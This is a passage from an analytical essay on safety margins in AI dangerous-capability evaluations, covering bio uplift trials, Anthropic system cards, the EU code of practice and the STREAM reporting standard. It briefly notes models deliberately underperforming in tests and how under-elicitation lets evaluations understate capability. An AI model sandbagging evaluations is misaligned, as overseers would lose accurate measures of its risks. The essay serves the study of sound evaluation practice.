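Opus 4 exceeds the limit of 2.8 whether "±" means the standard deviation or a 95% interval. Sonnet 4 just passes if it means the standard deviation, but fails if it means a 95% interval. Even with the standard deviation, the upper end of Sonnet 4's range would be 2.9 if the groups had eight people instead of nine. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3, partly from other evidence such as three days of testing by biosecurity specialists. It also noted that the trial used an earlier and probably less capable version of Sonnet 4, which is a simple kind of elicitation gap.

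The upper limit of 5 has a different defect, which is that no result could reach it. If the internet group averages 25%, and nobody can score more than 100%, the largest possible uplift is 100/25, or 4. Anthropic's alternative limit, a rise of 80 percentage points, was also unreachable, since the largest possible rise was 75. The margin below a threshold is reassuring only if the test could have produced a result that reached the threshold.

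The trial also gives a rough idea of how fast a margin can shrink. Under the same grading rubric, the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an average uplift of 1.53, which was 1.27 below the limit. Opus 4, released about three months later, closed almost 80% of that gap. With groups this small, part of the increase could be due to chance, but a developer that tests every six months would be unwise to assume that its next model will stay below the limit.

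### Several statistics in one system card

Anthropic used different thresholds and scoring methods for different tests of Opus 4. On two long virology tasks, a score below 50% was meant to rule out a dangerous level of capability, and a score above 80% was meant to indicate it. Scores in between called for further testing. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task, as the best of five attempts, and 72% on the other, as a pass@5. On a set of 33 weapons questions, it beat the experts on 17, below the limit of 27.

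Anthropic preferred the mean for a test of creative biology. Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but scored 0.81 when the graders took the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic argued that the mean was more faithful because an attacker would not know which of the 30 answers was right. This is a good reason, and it also makes pass@k a poor measure of advice that the user cannot check. Anthropic published both numbers, so readers can see that the choice matters, since the best answers scored almost twice as high as the average.

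*Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found that only one of seven developers, Anthropic, had reported an uplift trial.

### Assuming that the model is over the threshold

Anthropic called its release of Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards a "precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Ho and Berg, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, 2025). By 2026 it was doing the same for later models. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known kinds of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop new kinds.

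Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes CB-1. It had "conservatively treated" less capable models as having passed, so it treats Opus 5 the same way and applies the corresponding safeguards. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, it may also skip expensive investigations like uplift trials for a model that does not advance the frontier. If the safeguards for a threshold are already in place, it may discuss in less detail whether the model has crossed that threshold.

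This is a sensible way to deal with a margin that nobody can measure well. Once the safeguards are in place, the distance to CB-1 matters much less than how well the safeguards work. But the same problem arises at the next threshold, CB-2. Anthropic determined that Opus 5 had not reached CB-2, relying heavily on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5. Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 on automated tests, and slightly better on some, but Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was still stronger in this field.

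Comparing one model with another does not show how far either is from the threshold. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, warn that relying on such comparisons could have a ratcheting effect. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last accepted one, capabilities can reach a dangerous level through a series of small steps, none of which looks alarming. A report that uses such a comparison therefore also needs to state the earlier model's margin below the threshold.

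### The safety margin in the EU code

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's code of practice that covers the most advanced models, explicitly requires a safety margin. Following the code is optional, because a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act in other ways. The Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying rules on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

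Developers that sign the code agree to define tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do. The tiers have to be measurable, and at least one must be a tier that the model has not reached. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they have to include a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk". It must take into account possible limitations, changes and uncertainties in

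- the sources of risk, e.g. improvements in capability after the assessment
- the assessment itself, e.g. under-elicitation, or how accurate similar assessments have been in the past
- the safeguards, e.g. people getting round them or switching them off.

This explicitly covers progress and the elicitation gap. Sampling error and mismatch fall under a separate requirement for "high scientific and technical rigour". Evaluations need internal validity, which a developer can show with large enough samples, tests of statistical significance and power, and repeated runs under different conditions. They also need external validity, meaning that the results are a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Other researchers must also be able to reproduce the results.

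Developers must use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art, to minimise the risks that testers bring out too little of the model's ability and that the model deliberately underperforms. At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under assessment, and test the model with tools equivalent to those it will have in practice. This is close to Redwood Research's idea of a red team at least as capable as the attackers. Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared developers' published methods with the elicitation requirement, and found methods that included flexible token limits in hacking tests and pass@5 results in weapons tests.

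The chapter does not specify a percentile, a confidence level or a formula for the margin. It does not require a mean or a bound, and a developer may express its risk estimate as a word such as "moderate". A developer could therefore compare an average score of 40% with a threshold of 60% and call the 20-point difference its margin. To satisfy the code, that margin would have to be large enough for the uncertainties on the list, and the developer would have to justify its size.

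The code does at least give the regulator information it can use to challenge the margin. Before releasing a model, the developer has to send the Commission's AI Office a report covering the margin, all the relevant test results, the elicitation methods, and the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For its most capable models, it generally has to update this report at least every six months, so six months is a natural period for the allowance for progress to cover.

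Britain's nuclear inspectors also use the word "appropriate" for conservatism. They can apply it because they and operators have argued over safety cases for decades and have examples in common of too little and too much conservatism. The AI Office has no such history, so I expect the word to help it settle fewer disputes for some years.

### Means and maximums in STREAM

STREAM is a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capability. McCaslin and colleagues, who drafted it with comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies, expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative results in most cases. The mean describes typical behaviour. The maximum usually shows the most worrying output, and may also be an early sign of what the model could do with better software around it.

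Of its 28 criteria, those that matter most for a margin ask a developer to report

- the mean, maximum or other suitable statistics, with a reason for the choice
- a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs
- the elicitation methods, including limits on time or tokens
- results under different test conditions, or an admission that there are none
- which scores would show that the model has or lacks the capability, and whether the developer chose them before the test
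- a forecast for the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months if anyone will be able to download the model.

The standard covers the quality of reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion with a badly flawed test. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it for benchmarks and say that meeting it is not sufficient for uplift trials. The standard does not specify which of the reported numbers the developer should compare with the threshold.

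The examples in the standard show why that matters. They include results for an invented model:

| Test conditions | Mean score | 95% interval | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.3% | 42.1–52.5% | 68.8% |
| Better scaffolding | 52.6% | 47.9–57.3% | 71.2% |
| Better scaffolding, larger budget, best of five answers | 63.7% | 58.9–68.5% | 81.9% |

In another example, a panel of experts considers scores over 65% highly concerning. If that limit applied to the invented model, the standard mean would leave a comfortable margin of 17.7 points, or 12.5 after allowing for sampling error. With better elicitation, the mean in the last row would be only 1.3 points below the limit, and the upper end of its interval would be 3.5 points above it.

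The best runs are over 65% in all three rows. They show that the model can sometimes reach that level, but they depend on luck and on the number of runs. The upper end of an interval for the mean shows how high the average could plausibly be under those conditions. The developer has to decide in advance whether the threshold applies to the average or to what the model can sometimes reach. If one excellent answer would be enough to cause harm, and the user could recognise it, the bound should be on pass@k, with k set by the attacker's budget.

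McCaslin and colleagues also include an invented forecast that users will improve the model's performance by a factor of about 1.3 within three or four months. Multiplying the upper end of the standard interval, 52.5%, by 1.3 gives 68%. The model would then exceed the limit before the next six-monthly report, even without the better elicitation in the table. A developer should not simply apply the 1.3 to the last row as well, because some of the users' improvement may come from scaffolding that the testers have already tried.

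### An illustrative rule

The following rule is illustrative and does not come from any law or standard.

1. Before testing, state the threshold, the kind of attacker it concerns, and how long the result has to remain valid.
2. Report the mean, the highest result and the number of attempts.
3. Report the elicitation budget, including tokens, tools, training and the testers' working hours.
4. Calculate an upper 95% bound on the quantity that the threshold concerns, using the best elicitation tried. Add separate, stated allowances for elicitation not tried, for progress before the next test, and for the mismatch between the test and real harm.
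5. Compare this bound with the threshold. If the bound is higher, treat the model as having crossed the threshold until better evidence is available.

For the invented STREAM model, the report would give a mean of 63.7%, a best run of 81.9% and an upper bound of at least 68.5% before any further allowances. The upper end of the published 95% interval is slightly stricter than a one-sided 95% bound. The model would count as over the 65% limit.

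For the laboratory trial, the report would give a pooled estimate of 1.42 and a bound of about 2.4, from 153 people with four hours of training in using mid-2025 models. The highest result has no clear meaning because nobody attempted the tasks both with and without AI, so we can't tell which participant the models helped most. The allowance for progress would now have to cover more than a year, so a developer citing the trial for a 2026 model would do better to run a new test than to guess that allowance.

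A developer who sees the results before choosing between the mean and the best of 30 attempts can pick whichever passes. McCaslin and colleagues recommend registering in advance how the results will be interpreted, either publicly or with a credible outside body.

### Does the rule punish thorough testing?

A rule that compared the highest result with the threshold would, like the lowest-result rules for steel, reward developers who stop early. A statistical bound usually rewards more attempts, because the interval narrows. Suppose that the limit for some dangerous task is a 10% success rate and the model never succeeds. After ten attempts the upper 95% bound is 26%, and the model fails the rule. After 29 attempts it is 9.8%, and the model passes. Similarly, the upper end of the interval in the laboratory trial would fall to about 2 with three times as much data and the same central estimate.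 (This assumes that all the uncertainty shrinks with the amount of data. Some of it comes from differences between tasks, so the researchers would need more kinds of task as well as more people.)

The objection is much stronger for elicitation. A developer who spends a month improving the scaffolding will probably find a higher score than one who spends an afternoon. Reporting the elicitation budget exposes this difference in effort, but developers still have an incentive to try less. The allowance for untried elicitation can remove that incentive if it is larger for developers who tried less, much as Canada's bridge code allows less load on poorly investigated ground. For example, a regulator might require an extra 20 points after a week of elicitation and 5 after two months. Nobody yet has the data to set these figures well, and if the allowance is too small, developers will still gain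 by trying less.

### Methods that nobody has tried

Barnett and Thiergart's objection to upper bounds also applies to this rule, because allowing for untried elicitation means guessing about unknown methods. Few developers would have allowed for the 66 points that GPT-4 Turbo gained from better scaffolding.

The rule therefore requires only a bound like Redwood Research's, for a stated class of attacker and a limited period. The EU code also requires a developer to update its report when new methods seriously undermine its evaluations. Open models need a longer forecast because nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded.

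This reply does not seem to work for harm a model might cause on its own initiative, where the testers have no attacker to match. For those risks, a developer can still report the five items, but it should not describe the result as an upper bound. The safety case would have to rely on other evidence, such as safeguards that hold even if the model is more capable than the tests suggest.

### Thresholds that are already pessimistic

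A threshold may already include a margin, so comparing a pessimistic bound with a pessimistic threshold could count the same doubt twice. Anthropic considered a written plan a much weaker guide to real-world danger than a practical trial would be, but it used a similar uplift threshold for the written trial "to be conservative". Turning a good plan into a weapon also takes laboratory skill, materials and persistence, and every participant's plan contained critical failures.

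Suppose a developer believes that serious danger begins at an uplift of 3 but fears that tests understate a model's uplift by a factor of 1.5. It could lower the threshold to 2 and compare it with the laboratory trial's upper figure of 2.62. Or it could keep the threshold at 3 and multiply 2.62 by 1.5 to get 3.93. Either way, the result is 31% over the threshold. If the developer makes both adjustments, it compares 3.93 with 2, and the result is 97% over.

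The remedy is to include each allowance in either the bound or the threshold, but not both, and to say which. I would put them all in the bound and define the threshold as the best estimate of where the harm becomes unacceptable. A reviewer can then see the total pessimism, as in the "best estimate plus uncertainty" method for reactors. A developer that prefers a cautious threshold can keep it if it leaves the same allowance out of the bound.

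A threshold that seems cautious is not reason enough to drop the bound, because some thresholds are less cautious than they look. One example is the uplift threshold of 5, which the planning trial could not reach. Anthropic also says it is not sure how uplift in an evaluation translates into real-world uplift.

### The cost of false alarms

A developer that treats a harmless model as dangerous may delay a useful product or block biologists with legitimate questions. The rule will cause many such errors. If there is a 13% chance that the models in the laboratory trial exceeded the hypothetical limit of 2, a regulator that acts as though they did has an 87% chance of being wrong.

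That can still be the right decision. On average, acting is better than not acting if missing a dangerous model does more than 87/13, or about seven, times as much harm as a false alarm. That ratio of harms seems well above seven for a model that might help someone start an epidemic, but it may be below seven for one that might help people write slightly better spam. If a regulator finds the ratio too low for some capability, it can use a 75% or 80% bound instead of a 95% one, and should say so openly.

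The burden of using the bound also depends on what happens when it exceeds the threshold. Under the rule, the developer should only treat the model as having crossed the threshold until better evidence is available, and crossing a threshold need not mean a ban. Anthropic released Opus 4 with more safeguards, and it has exemptions from the filters for approved users of later models. A further trial may also be cheap compared with the delay. As with retests of steel, the rules would have to stop developers from repeating the trial until the model passes.
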